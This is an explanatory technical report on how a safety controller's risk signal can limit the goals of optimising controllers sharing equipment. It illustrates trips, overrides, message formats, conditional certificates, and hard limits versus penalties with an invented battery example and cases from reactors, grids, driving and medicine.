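# How a safety controller's risk signal limits the goals of other AI controllers

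## How one controller's risk limits what another pursues

In a power station, chemical plant or battery store, several automated controllers often share the same equipment. One keeps it safe, while the optimising controllers try to get as much output, money or speed from it as they can. The safety controller sends the others a risk signal, which is either its current estimate of the danger or a limit calculated from that estimate, and they lower their goals to match. When this works, they reduce the strain on the equipment before an emergency system has to stop it.

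Engineers working on nuclear reactors, aircraft engines, quarry vehicles and road traffic have each built or proposed parts of this idea, mostly under different names. Researchers have also tested versions of it in fusion experiments and insulin pumps.

### The parts and their names

A controller is a device or program that measures something, compares the measurement with a wanted value and acts on the difference. A thermostat does this with room temperature. NIST's *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists what a controller needs around it: sensors to measure with, actuators such as valves, switches and motors to act through, and communication between them. The wanted value is the controller's target. (Engineers usually say "set point".)

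Some controllers also have an objective, a quantity they make as large or as small as possible. A thermostat only has to reach a set temperature, such as 20 °C, but a program that trades electricity picks its targets each hour to earn as much as it can. A limit is a bound that the controller may not cross while pursuing its objective. Limits strongly affect what such a controller does, because the best result often lies at a limit. If more power earns more money, a program limited to 600 kW will usually run at 600 kW. Similarly, a chemical plant is typically most profitable at a point where several limits meet.

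The safety controller is meant to keep the process away from harm. The risk state is its current estimate of how close and how serious the danger is. The risk signal carries this estimate, or a limit derived from it, to other systems. A dependent system is an optimising controller that receives the signal and must restrict itself in response.

The running example is an invented battery that can deliver 1,000 kW. It heats up as it works, and too much heat can damage the cells or set them on fire, so a safety controller tracks the temperature. The controller allows the full 1,000 kW up to 45 °C and no power at 55 °C. Two programs draw on the battery. A trading program requests 600 kW to sell to the grid, worth 60 euros per megawatt-hour (the energy that 1,000 kW delivers in an hour). A vehicle-charging scheduler requests 400 kW for parked electric cars, worth 150 euros per megawatt-hour. The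 requests add up to 1,000 kW, so the battery can meet both in full up to 45 °C. The example doesn't yet specify how much power to allow at 50 °C, for instance, or which program should then get less than it requested.

### Trip, override and self-restriction

Suppose the battery passes 45 °C and keeps warming. The bluntest remedy is a trip, which is an automatic shutdown or disconnection. A breaker opens, and both programs lose all their power at once. The great advantage of a trip is that it needs no cooperation from either program.

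An override is a narrower mechanism, in which a component between a program and the battery replaces the program's command with a safer one. Wade's *Override (Selector) Control* describes the classic industrial form, where one measured quantity governs the process in normal operation and another takes over in abnormal conditions to keep the process from crossing a limit. *Override Control*, a process-safety glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes the hardware as two control loops connected to one valve or motor, with logic that switches the second loop in. A newer relative, the safety filter, changes a proposed command only as much as needed to satisfy a safety condition. On the battery, an override might cut the trading program's 600 kW command to 300 kW before it reaches the power electronics, while the program continues to request 600 kW.

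Under self-restriction, the safety controller sends its signal to the programs themselves, and they plan again with less power. Unlike the other two arrangements, this one lets the programs use data about their own work to decide how to reduce power. The scheduler, for example, has data on which cars leave in an hour and which stay until morning, while the safety controller only measures temperature. A program with such data can usually find a less disruptive way to use less power than a component that simply cuts the command.

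*Limit, Selector, and Override Controls*, a section of an online textbook on industrial control, illustrates the difference between a trip and an override with a variable-speed pump that draws from a well and maintains customers' water pressure. If the well runs low, the pump can run dry and ruin its seals. A level switch that shuts off the motor protects the pump but leaves customers without water. The textbook calls this a "hard" override, but in this report's terms it is a trip. The "soft" version adds a second controller that tracks the water level. Each controller calculates a pump speed, and the pump runs at the lower of the two. As the well empties, the pump slows down and draws less water from it, while customers keep some pressure.

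The soft version still has a weakness, which engineers call windup. While the level controller controls the pump, the pressure controller keeps calculating a speed that has no effect. Many controllers of this kind add up their error over time, so the pressure controller's accumulated error grows, and it must first work off that error when it regains control. In the textbook's furnace example, a cap on air temperature protects the brick lining, but the controller for the molten metal winds up while the cap is in force, and the metal later overshoots its target. Industrial engineers therefore already had a reason to send the overridden controller a signal as well as override it, because the signal stops it from accumulating error while its output has no effect.

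### Why lower the goal before the trip

A trip from full power can stop a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design, from producing electricity for a day and a half. The cause is xenon-135, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons. A running reactor burns much of it off. After a trip the burning stops, but iodine left in the fuel keeps decaying into xenon, and the level peaks after roughly ten hours. According to *Recovery from a Poison Outage*, course notes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, operators have about 40 minutes to get the reactor going before the xenon prevents it: 2 to confirm the shutdown, 23 to find and clear the cause, 11 to restart the chain reaction and 4 to raise power. The lecture slides *Reactivity Control Devices* (2004) are less optimistic. They say that operators must decide to restart within about 20 minutes of the trip, but that reviewing a trip always takes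 longer, so the reactor may stay down for about 36 hours.

CANDU designers therefore added two gentler measures that act before a trip. A "setback" lowers power at a controlled rate until the troublesome measurement returns to its permitted range or power reaches a preset floor. A "stepback" cuts power suddenly by dropping four absorbing rods into the core, and the control system can stop the rods partway. When the turbine fails, the stepback ends at 60% of full power because, according to the slides, the xenon stays manageable over that drop and the reactor can keep running. The IAEA notes say both measures exist to prevent unnecessary trips. They can still cut power deeply, since a setback for an overheated moderator (the heavy water that slows the neutrons) may go down to 2%. The regulating system, which is the reactor's everyday controller, triggers both measures from its own instruments,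 so unlike a risk signal, they require no message from the shutdown systems.

A trip also leads to a restart, and restarts are dangerous. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) repeats an industry estimate that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. The estimate comes from a 1995 guideline, which cites 1992 data on large property losses. A 2010 study that the CSB also cites found that half of refinery incidents occurred during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Neither figure isolates restarts after an emergency trip. In 2001, a failed startup at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, sent an unusually large amount of half-reacted plastic into a holding tank, where it gave off gas and blocked the vent. Twelve hours after the startup attempt, workers tried to open the tank. The cover blew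 off, and three of them died.

Besides cost, another argument for self-restriction is that an optimiser without risk information can request too much. A trading program with no information about the battery's temperature will not request less power as the cells warm up. If prices rise on a hot afternoon, it will request as much as it can at the worst time. An override can hold it back, but the program may meanwhile keep selling electricity that the battery will not deliver.

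Designers could instead fix a low limit in advance, but they would have to set it for the worst case, so the battery would run below its capacity on every cool day. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) makes this loss of performance its main argument for assessing risk while a system runs. For example, if the safe distance between cars is fixed at design time, an automated car may drive too cautiously, perhaps without any gain in safety. A distance that follows the current risk could be shorter in good conditions and longer in bad ones.

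### Why the trip stays

Self-restriction works only if the risk estimate is right, the message arrives, and every program obeys it in time. A trip depends on none of this, so the designs that lower power gently also keep a trip as a backup. The well keeps its level switch in case somebody has adjusted the level controller badly or the selecting logic fails. The textbook adds that the level controller must act at a higher water level than the switch, or the switch will always act first. For the same reason, the battery's first restriction is set well below 55 °C.

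Schneider and colleagues hold a similar view of AI-based risk assessment. They would like such outer layers to work well enough that the last line of defence hardly ever acts, but that last line must still exist and is responsible for safety. In CANDU reactors, it consists of two shutdown systems. Each can reduce power to an acceptable level without the other, and each has its own instruments, independent of the everyday controller.

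In *Controlling interactions with other systems*, Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat drew virtual boundaries around driverless quarry haulers in a Volvo simulator. A hauler slowed down or stopped when an obstacle was in its yellow range. The red range marked the emergency stopping distance.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest related mechanism is the interlock, a rule that blocks an action unless conditions permit it. EDF and AREVA's *General architecture of the Instrumentation and Control systems* (2012) describes a design for a British nuclear plant with interlocks that stop operators from resetting automatic safety functions at the wrong moment. An interlock either allows an action or blocks it, whereas an override can limit it partially. Overrides also have a long history. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) cites a 1970 paper by Maarleveld and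 Rijnsdorp on constrained control of distillation columns, which separate liquids by boiling.

The line of communication comes from supervisory control, in which one controller's output serves as the input of others, as NIST's *Control Server* defines the term. *Supervisory Control* describes a typical case, where a powerful computer calculates how to run a chemical plant most efficiently and sends new set points to the simpler controllers below it. A risk signal needs a similar line, but with the optimiser as the receiver rather than the sender.

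Kurd, Kelly and colleagues came close to the full arrangement in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*. They proposed a framework, with a safety argument, in which one layer assesses risk in flight and gives new safety objectives to several adaptive controllers, which manage fuel flow, inlet vanes and the exhaust nozzle. In their example, the engine normally keeps a margin of 6.6% from surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can destroy it. When the aircraft must avoid a collision, the margin falls to 1%, because maximum thrust then matters more than protecting the engine. A risk signal can therefore loosen a limit as well as tighten it, if there is a greater danger elsewhere. They also warned that a sudden change of bounds might itself jolt the engine.

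Later work made limits that change during operation more concrete. *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022) describes a layer that kept heat-exchanger temperatures within bounds, one of which changed over time, while the reactor followed changing demand. In the paper's scheme, a program that diagnoses faults could supply updates to the bounds. AI agents have since been used as supervisors, as the title of *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) indicates.

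In computer science, "constraint propagation" usually means a way of solving puzzles such as sudoku, in which a program narrows the possible values of each variable until few or none remain. The name would also fit fairly well for the way one controller's risk limits what another pursues, but it already refers to that technique, which involves no danger and no second controller.

### From a warm battery to a smaller sale

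Six links connect the battery's temperature to the programs' behaviour. First, the safety controller *estimates* the danger from its sensors, and may also predict the temperature ten minutes ahead. It then sends a *message*, which might contain a temperature, a risk score or a number of kilowatts.

Unless the message already gives a limit in kilowatts, some component must convert the risk signal into one, and this is difficult. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of risk measures for road traffic, finds that many kinds of controller, from simple traffic-signal rules to safety filters, can use the same description of risk. But the conversion depends on how the vehicles move, how the controller predicts their paths and how it treats uncertainty, and a risk score alone is not a valid safety condition.

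When two programs share one battery, the limit also needs a *division* between them. A total of 500 kW could be split evenly, for example, or the cars could get 400 kW and trading 100 kW. *Timing* matters too, because a reduced share helps only if it takes effect while the cells are still some degrees below 55 °C. The last part is the *response*: whether the trading program sells less, the scheduler makes some of the cars wait, and the power drawn from the battery falls.

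## How a safety controller estimates risk and what it tells the others

Suppose the battery's cells have reached 50 °C and are warming by half a degree a minute. They are 5 degrees below the limit at which all power must stop, and at this rate they will reach it in 10 minutes. The fans may catch up or some cars may finish charging before then, so the safety controller might also use records of earlier hot days to estimate a 30% chance that the cells reach the limit within 15 minutes. Each of these three numbers is an incomplete measure of the same danger.

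### Distance and time

Distance to the limit is the easiest to measure, because it takes only a sensor and a fixed number to compare with. It also converts easily into a rule. Road-safety researchers, for example, treat any obstacle nearer than a car's braking distance as critical, sometimes adding a margin and an allowance for the system's delay. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that distance measures supply their own threshold, unlike time measures. A related ratio divides the distance to a possible collision by the car's shortest stopping distance. If the ratio is below 1, braking will no longer prevent the crash.

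Distance ignores the rate of change. Cells at 50 °C that are cooling are safer than cells at 48 °C that gain two degrees a minute. Time-to-collision, which Hayward introduced for road traffic in 1972, accounts for this by dividing the gap between two cars by the speed at which it is closing. A gap of 30 metres closing at 10 metres per second leaves 3 seconds. The battery's 10 minutes comes from the same calculation. But the programs need a measure of the time left to react. For this, traffic researchers use the time until braking must begin. If the cells go on warming for four minutes after the power drops, the programs have only six of the 10 minutes to react.

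A measure such as time-to-collision depends on a prediction of how the cars will move, and a crude prediction can miss the danger entirely. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that treats each car as a point moving at constant speed. The model works well when one car follows another. At an intersection, however, two points are very unlikely to reach the same spot at the same instant, so the model usually predicts an infinite time-to-collision, even when the real cars would hit each other. Predicting the whole area each car will occupy solves much of this problem. But no single measure covers every kind of conflict, and the paper recommends using several together for urban intersections.

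The thresholds vary too. A common one for time-to-collision is 1.5 seconds, but *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* also cites a study of intersections without traffic lights that arrived at 1.15 seconds. A battery designer would also have to decide how many minutes are too few.

### Probability and false alarms

A probability can reflect evidence that distance and time leave out, such as the weather or a module's history of faults. But serious harm is rare, so there are few examples to learn from. Some traffic researchers therefore use extreme value theory, fitting a statistical curve to the most extreme near misses and extending it to the point of collision. Anis and colleagues used this method to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

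A probability also needs a horizon, the period it covers. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) examines two ways to handle this in tokamaks, fusion machines that hold hot gas in a magnetic field and can suddenly lose control of it in a "disruption". Survival analysis models the time until the disruption, so it can give the risk for any horizon. The other method predicts only whether a disruption will occur within one fixed horizon. Most moments in a long experiment are far from any disruption and show little sign of it. A survival model must also fit these long times until disruption, although the alarm depends only on the near future.

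The controller's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the cells overheat. When it estimates 30%, for example, the cells should go on to overheat about 30% of the time. An estimator can rank dangers correctly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if all its values are three times too high. A person who only looks for the hottest battery on a site wouldn't notice the error, but a program that converts the probability into kilowatts would give up far too much power.

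The alarm threshold needs its own calibration. In the tokamak study, the researchers set the threshold using one dataset, then counted false alarms per 24 hours of normal operation on another. They evaluated the risk estimate separately, so they could tell whether a poor alarm came from the estimate or the threshold.

Even a good estimator can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the battery overheats in one of every 1,000 ten-minute periods, and the estimator catches 90% of those cases and wrongly warns in 1% of the others. In 10,000 periods, or about ten weeks, it would give 9 correct warnings and about 100 false ones.

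A longer forecast usually makes matters worse. More can change in an hour than in ten minutes: cars leave, prices fall, clouds arrive. *A machine-learning approach to predict postprandial hypoglycemia* describes this trade-off for people with type 1 diabetes, whose blood sugar can fall dangerously low after a meal. The researchers chose a 30-minute horizon, which gives a patient time to eat something sugary while the forecast is still acceptably accurate. Patients who want earlier warnings can have them if they put up with many false alarms. (One algorithm for stopping an insulin pump used horizons of 30 to 70 minutes, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*.)

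Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence, but the system will miss more real danger. A study described in *Type 1 Diabetes Hypoglycemia Prediction Algorithms* ran several prediction methods side by side and stopped the insulin when enough of them agreed. The system caught 84% of night-time episodes of low blood sugar when two methods had to agree, and 60% when three did. Designers can also make the system wait until a warning has lasted for a set time. *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025) used a 200-millisecond window on a large tokamak in England and notes that waiting may increase the number of missed disruptions.

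It isn't always clear which alarms are false. Some of the JET alarms came close to an instability in the plasma that did not end in a disruption. When the researchers counted these as correct detections, the false alarm rate fell and the success rate rose significantly, although the detector had not changed. A warning can also look false because it worked. If the programs cut their power in response and the cells level off at 52 °C, the records will contain a warning but no overheating. A designer who counted that as a false alarm would make the controller less sensitive even though its warning had worked.

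### Four components instead of one score

Salah, Li and Wang, who wrote the roadside-sensing review, propose a risk state with four components. Exposure is the number of road users or possible conflicts present. Imminence is how close a developing encounter is to a collision. Potential severity depends on speeds and who is involved, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Persistence is whether the danger is momentary, sustained or growing. For the battery, exposure might be the number of people working nearby, imminence the minutes until the cells reach 55 °C, potential severity the energy stored in them, and persistence the time they have spent above 45 °C.

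Salah, Li and Wang keep the components separate partly because different controllers need different ones. A car needs imminence because it may have to brake at once. A traffic light can use persistence, holding all directions on red for longer from the next cycle onwards if close calls keep happening. A single score would hide the difference between a module that suddenly heats up and a battery that has been slightly too warm all day, since both might score 6 out of 10. The sudden heating calls for reducing power within minutes, while the prolonged warmth calls for planning to sell less electricity that evening.

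The components also use some measurements that arrive too late for a warning. Suppose a turning car clears a crossing and a cyclist rides into the same patch of road 1.2 seconds later. That interval, the post-encroachment time, is a good record of a narrow escape, but it can't be calculated until the cyclist has entered and the encounter is over. The review therefore leaves observed post-encroachment times out of imminence and counts recent low values towards exposure and persistence. A value predicted from current positions and speeds can still give a warning. The battery's highest temperature of the day also arrives too late to set that day's limits, but it can help set the next day's.

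The four-part risk state is still a proposal. The control studies in the review illustrate how controllers could use such information, but they don't validate the scheme. Each designer would have to define and weigh the components. Salah, Li and Wang warn that a controller acting on an uncalibrated risk signal inherits every earlier weakness, even if the controller is well tuned.

### What the message contains

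After estimating the risk, the safety controller could send any of six kinds of message. The examples below are for the battery at 50 °C.

| Message | Example | What the dependent system must already know | What the message leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop flag | "Stop" | How to stop without causing damage | How serious the danger is, and whether less power would be enough |
| Level | 2 on a scale from 0 to 3 | How much to reduce at each level | Differences within a level |
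| Numerical limit | At most 500 kW | How much power it is using | The reason, and how fast the danger is growing |
| Price | 80 euros extra per megawatt-hour | What its own work is worth | Any firm bound on the total |
| Risk vector | 10 minutes to 55 °C, plus the other three components | How its own power affects the danger | What it is allowed to do |
| Conditional certificate | 500 kW while the cooling works | Whether the conditions hold | Dangers that the designers did not foresee |

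A stop flag is almost impossible to misread, so the sender is responsible for needless stops and the dependent system only for failing to obey. If the signal is a level instead, the dependent system must also interpret it correctly. OpenADR, a standard for messages between grid operators and customers' equipment, has a simple message type with four values, where 0 means normal operation and 1 means moderate. Plaid's *OpenADR Events overview* calls it by far the most common type. Devices must support every message type to comply with the standard, but they don't need special logic for each one, so a grid operator can't tell from a device's compliance how much power it will save at level 2.

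Two Swedish grid operators divide this work differently. According to flex-wiki's *OpenADR*, E.ON sends customers a maximum power in kilowatts for a 15-minute period. Ellevio sends only "Curtail" or "Restore", and the customer applies a limit that both sides agreed on beforehand. E.ON can vary the limit and check the result, but needs live power readings from the customer. Ellevio's version is simpler to connect and needs no live metering, but a customer whose stored limit is outdated could obey "Curtail" promptly and still draw too much power. The trade association's *Supplement to industry recommendation Conditional grid connections* (2025) explains that by 2024 the operators saw a need to align such details, but flex-wiki reports that they had not fully done so when the supplement came out.

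With a numerical limit, the sender is responsible for the number and the dependent system for staying below it. A price doesn't divide responsibility this way. A surcharge of 80 euros per megawatt-hour would stop the battery's trading program, which earns 60, and leave the charging scheduler running. If the market price then rose to 200 euros, trading would be profitable again, and the program would request its 600 kW however hot the cells were. The program would have broken no rule, so the safety controller would be responsible for the result. Nordman, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming Demand Response using OpenADR 3.0*, make the same point about local power lines. Even a separate price for each neighbourhood would not guarantee that demand stays within a line's capacity, and low prices when renewable power is plentiful may create new peaks. They conclude that grids need a separate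 way to manage capacity.

A price is also easy to misread outside its own market. OASIS's *Energy Interoperation Version 1.0*, a standard for energy messages, says the definition of price and reliability information depends on the market context. When a price and an emergency message overlap, the OpenADR Alliance's *OpenADR 3 for DER Grid Code Management and Building Operating Envelopes* (2025) advises that grid reliability should normally come first. The OpenADR standard lets senders mark the priority of their messages so that receivers can tell which to follow.

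A risk vector gives the dependent system the most information and the most responsibility. If the trading program receives "10 minutes to 55 °C" and decides that 600 kW is fine, and if this causes a problem, it's hard to say whether the estimate, the message or the program was at fault. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for exchanging data between industrial machines, rules out a similar use of safety data in its robotics standard. A robot system can publish its safety state, but the standard describes this data as informational and not intended for functional safety applications under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. A scheduling program could still use the data to send fewer parts to a stopped robot, but the function that protects people has to get its information another way.

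### Certificates with conditions

With a conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, the designers do the interpreting in advance. *WAP: Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2015) describes a ConSert as a set of guarantees, each with conditions. A condition can be a demand, which is a safety property that another system must guarantee, or runtime evidence, which is a fact that the system checks during operation, such as the outside temperature. Safety experts or an independent body check the argument and issue the certificate before the system goes into use. The machines then determine automatically which guarantees currently hold.

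The example is a round baler, a farm machine that rolls cut grass or straw into bales. A tractor pulls it, but during automated baling the baler controls the tractor's speed and steering. When a bale is full, the tractor stops and the baler ejects it. The tractor must not start moving by itself then, because somebody may be standing nearby. According to the analysis, protection must meet level *d* of the agricultural safety standard near houses, where bystanders are more common, but only the less demanding level *c* elsewhere.

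The certificate has three guarantees, from best to worst. In simplified form, they are:

- full automation everywhere = the tractor guarantees level *d*
- full automation in certain areas = the tractor guarantees at least level *c* AND the baler is away from houses
- very limited automation = always true

Suppose the tractor guarantees only level *c*. In a remote field, the second line is true, so the baler may use all its functions. As it approaches a village, a position check against a map turns false and only the last line still holds. The baler then loses, for example, automatic steering or permission to set the tractor moving from a standstill. This happens without a fault or anyone estimating a probability. The paper assumes that the position check is safe enough to rely on, but in a real machine somebody would have to prove it.

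The check starts with the systems that depend on no others. They establish their own guarantees and pass them up, until the baling application at the top can establish its own. Under an assumed industry agreement, the maker of that application is responsible for the whole combination, because safe parts don't automatically make a safe whole. The tractor's maker can guarantee how the tractor responds to a command, but can't know what the baler will command or where.

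ConSerts are an early, partial version of the Digital Dependability Identity, a machine-readable file that contains a component's safety requirements, the argument that the component meets them, and the supporting evidence. The component's maker keeps the file up to date for the component's whole life. Manufacturers could also use it during design to check whether a supplier's part fits their system.

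A certificate gives optimisers precise but coarse information. For the battery, it might allow full power only while the cooling pump works and two thermometers agree, and much less otherwise. It can't express that the pump will probably fail within the hour. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider and colleagues suggest investigating certificates that calculate with probabilities, but existing ones use only true and false.

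### Capability and risk

The baler's certificate mainly describes what the machines can do safely. Schneider and colleagues call this dynamic capability assessment, and distinguish it from dynamic risk assessment, which tracks how dangerous the current situation is. For example, worn brakes reduce a car's capability, and children playing beside the road raise the risk. A designer needs both assessments because the same fault can be harmless in one place and serious in another. With both, a car with a weak sensor might continue along an empty road, even though a rule written for the worst case would stop it.

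Schneider and colleagues think capability assessment can reach the reliability that safety standards require fairly easily, because it uses ordinary engineering methods and simple true-or-false functions. Risk assessment, however, may need AI models to predict what people and vehicles will do next. They consider it an open research question whether safety measures for such models can be as effective as those for conventional software, so they leave a simpler last line of defence underneath.

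The assessments can also overlap. Doubt about a camera image may count as reduced capability and again as increased risk. If the battery's thermometer is unreliable and each assessment therefore cuts the permitted power by 20%, the limit falls from 1,000 kW to 640 kW, although the designers meant such a fault to lower it by only 200 kW. For this reason, Schneider and colleagues advise designers to divide the two tasks carefully.

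### Where to calculate the limit

For the battery, it is better for the safety controller to calculate the limit itself than to send out the risk and let each dependent system interpret it. The cells warm up according to the total power, and neither the trading program nor the scheduler has data on the other's plans. At 50 °C, the trading program might treat 500 kW as cautious enough, while the scheduler treats its usual 400 kW as safe. Each interpretation could be reasonable on its own, but the total would be 900 kW.

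Calculating risk centrally also leaves fewer rules to check. Fraunhofer's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), an essay by the safety engineer Mario Trapp, argues that even systems that calculate collision probabilities do not really reason about risk, because engineers decide what is acceptable and write the rules the systems follow. Trapp wants that decision to stay with people. If he is right, a dependent system that interprets risk must follow a conversion rule that somebody has approved. Ten programs from ten companies would need ten such rules instead of the one needed for a central calculation, and each might need another check after a software update.

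Experiments in automated driving give some support for a shared safety calculation. *CoSafe* (2026) describes a safety layer that monitors several vehicles at once, identifies the unsafe ones and calculates coordinated safe paths for them. It was tested with seven different driving systems in a traffic benchmark. Safety violations fell by 87.80% on average, and the driving score rose by 70.03%, so the added safety did not reduce driving performance. The layer also worked when different vehicles used different driving systems. But CoSafe overrides a vehicle's own plan instead of sending it a limit to plan with. The result therefore supports calculating safe behaviour for the whole group, but gives less evidence about how well the vehicles would have responded to a message.

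Local interpretation makes more sense when the same danger calls for different limits on different machines. A loaded truck needs more room to stop than a small car, so a warning about the same pedestrian should slow the truck sooner. Even one machine may need different rules at different moments. Trapp's example is a small driverless passenger vehicle in a crowd. Above 5 km/h, it stops whenever a pedestrian comes too close. That rule would leave it stuck once it had stopped, so from a standstill it creeps into gaps and monitors whether people make way. A central controller would need a detailed, current model of every vehicle to set these limits correctly. The vehicle already has most of that data and can convert the warning into a limit on board, using a rule that engineers have checked in advance, as in a ConSert.

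The dependent system nearly always has better information than the safety controller about how to meet a limit. Energiföretagen Sverige's *Industry recommendation conditional grid connections* explains that a grid operator lacks the tools and knowledge to decide how a customer should adapt the equipment behind the meter. For solar panels and batteries, the OpenADR Alliance likewise proposes that the utility send a requirement, such as a maximum export, and that a company managing many customers' devices choose what each device does. This works without the utility knowing the make of any device or the company knowing the reason for the request. It also limits the utility's liability, since a direct command could disrupt a customer's equipment. The Alliance is promoting its own standard, but it also observes that American utilities seem to have made little use of direct control, even though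 California requires solar inverters to support it.

OpenADR 3 allows several values in one message, so a battery's safety controller could send a binding limit of 500 kW together with its predicted limit for ten minutes later and the four risk components. The programs would have to follow only the binding limit, but they could use the other values to plan. For example, they could avoid selling electricity that the battery will probably be too hot to deliver in the next half hour.

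## How an optimiser turns a risk signal into a limit

A program that receives a limit has to find the best plan that the limit still allows. In mathematical notation, its problem is:

maximise *J(u)* subject to *g(u)* ≤ *b(r)*

- *u* is the action that the program chooses. For the battery, it is a pair of numbers: the power for trading and the power for charging.
- *J(u)* is the objective, here the income in euros per hour.
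- *g(u)* is the quantity that the limit restricts, here the total power.
- *r* is the risk, here the cell temperature.
- *b(r)* is the limit, which shrinks as the risk rises.

A change in risk alters only *b*. Each megawatt-hour earns as much as before, and the program still maximises income, but over fewer plans. An optimiser that re-solves the problem every minute can use the new limit at once, whereas a policy trained by reinforcement learning may have no step where a new limit can be applied.

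Designers have to choose the shape of *b*. The simplest choice for the battery is a straight line from 1,000 kW at 45 °C to zero at 55 °C, so the limit falls by 100 kW per degree and is 500 kW at 50 °C. Designers could also use steps or a curve, as some insulin pumps do when they scale down a dose.

### What the limit costs

Suppose one company runs both programs and plans them together. Without a limit, trading earns 36 euros an hour (600 kW at 60 euros per megawatt-hour) and charging earns 60 euros (400 kW at 150 euros), for a total of 96 euros. With a 500 kW limit, the best plan gives charging its full 400 kW, because it earns more per kilowatt-hour, and leaves 100 kW for trading, which earns 6 euros. The total falls to 66 euros, so the limit costs the company 30 euros an hour.

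The shadow price of a limit is how much the objective would improve if the limit were one unit looser. At 50 °C, one more megawatt for an hour would go to trading, so the shadow price is 60 euros per megawatt-hour. Below 45 °C, it is zero, because the programs don't request more than the battery can deliver. Above 51 °C, the limit falls below 400 kW and reduces the charging, so the shadow price rises to 150 euros.

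If a fire would cost 3 million euros and the limit would prevent it, giving up 30 euros an hour is worthwhile when the chance of fire exceeds 1 in 100,000 per hour. At that rate, a battery kept constantly at 50 °C would catch fire about once every 11 years. If the limit prevented only half of the fires, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 50,000 per hour.

The same method can help to decide how low the limit should be. Lowering it from 500 to 400 kW costs another 6 euros an hour, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of fire by more than 2 in a million per hour. The next 100 kW would come from the cars and cost 15 euros an hour, so cutting it would have to reduce the chance by more than 5 in a million. Nobody is likely to know such small probabilities this precisely, but the calculation still shows how small a risk is enough to justify the limit.

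### Five ways to apply the risk

The formula above uses a hard limit, which rules out every plan over 500 kW, however much it would earn. Designers can also subtract a safety margin from the limit, apply a penalty for exceeding it, rank it above other rules, or use a safety filter to correct the programs' requests afterwards. The table shows the battery's plan at 50 °C under each method, and its last column gives the total power if the trading price jumps from 60 to 250 euros per megawatt-hour.

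| Method | Trading (kW) | Charging (kW) | Income (euros per hour) | Total power after the price jump (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 600 | 400 | 96 | 1,000 |
| Hard limit of 500 kW | 100 | 400 | 66 | 500 |
| Hard limit with a margin of 100 kW | 0 | 400 | 60 | 400 |
| Penalty of 100 euros per megawatt-hour above 500 kW | 100 | 400 | 66 | 1,000 |
| Ranking, with the 500 kW limit first and income second | 100 | 400 | 66 | 500 |
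| Safety filter that changes the requests as little as possible | 350 | 150 | 43.50 | 500 |

A hard limit guarantees that the chosen plan stays within 500 kW, if such a plan exists, but not that 500 kW is safe. The best plan usually lies exactly at the limit, so even a small error matters. If the thermometer reads one degree too low, the cells are really at 51 °C and the limit should be 400 kW.

A margin of 100 kW would cover that error, at a cost of 6 euros an hour. Choosing the margin's size is difficult, because one that covers every imaginable error might leave no power at all. One solution, called conformal prediction, is to use past prediction errors to find a margin that should cover, say, 95% of future ones. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) calculates such margins before the controller starts, so they take no extra computing time during operation.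 The guarantee is then probabilistic, and a margin based on last year's errors may be too small if the battery has aged since.

A margin can also depend on how severe the worst cases are. In *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) used conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. For the battery, a CVaR limit might require the cell temperature to average below 55 °C across the worst 5% of predicted cases. They proved that such a limit keeps the system safe with a probability of at least 95% over one planning period. But the guarantee weakens over successive plans. If each plan has a 90% guarantee, the proven bound falls to zero after ten plans, although the real chance of staying safe may be much higher.

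They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that pushed a box into a partly filled bookcase. The robot's uncertainty about the slot's position was larger than the gap on either side of the box. With the least cautious setting, the box hit its surroundings in 27% of trials and the robot succeeded in 55%. With the most cautious setting, the box never hit its surroundings and the robot succeeded in 82% of trials, so caution helped the robot succeed. However, they ran only 11 trials per setting, and each decision took about 24 times too long for real-time use. The working version also replaced the hard CVaR limit with a penalty, so the proof no longer applied to it.

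### When a reward outweighs a penalty

With a penalty, the optimiser always finds an answer, even when no plan satisfies the limit. But like a price signal, a penalty enforces the limit only while breaking it costs more than it earns. At 50 °C, a penalty of 100 euros per megawatt-hour above 500 kW works well at first. The extra power would go to trading, which earns 60 euros per megawatt-hour, so exceeding the limit would lose 40.

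Now the trading price rises to 250 euros. If the programs stay within the limit, their best plan is to trade with all 500 kW and earn 125 euros an hour. If they run at 1,000 kW, they earn 210 euros and pay a penalty of 50, which leaves 160. Breaking the limit therefore earns them 35 euros an hour more.

The penalty can also fail without any change in price. At 53 °C, the limit is 200 kW, and each further megawatt-hour would go to the cars and earn 150 euros. This is more than the 100-euro penalty, so the programs would keep charging at 400 kW. A tighter limit usually has a higher shadow price, so a fixed penalty tends to become too weak as the danger grows.

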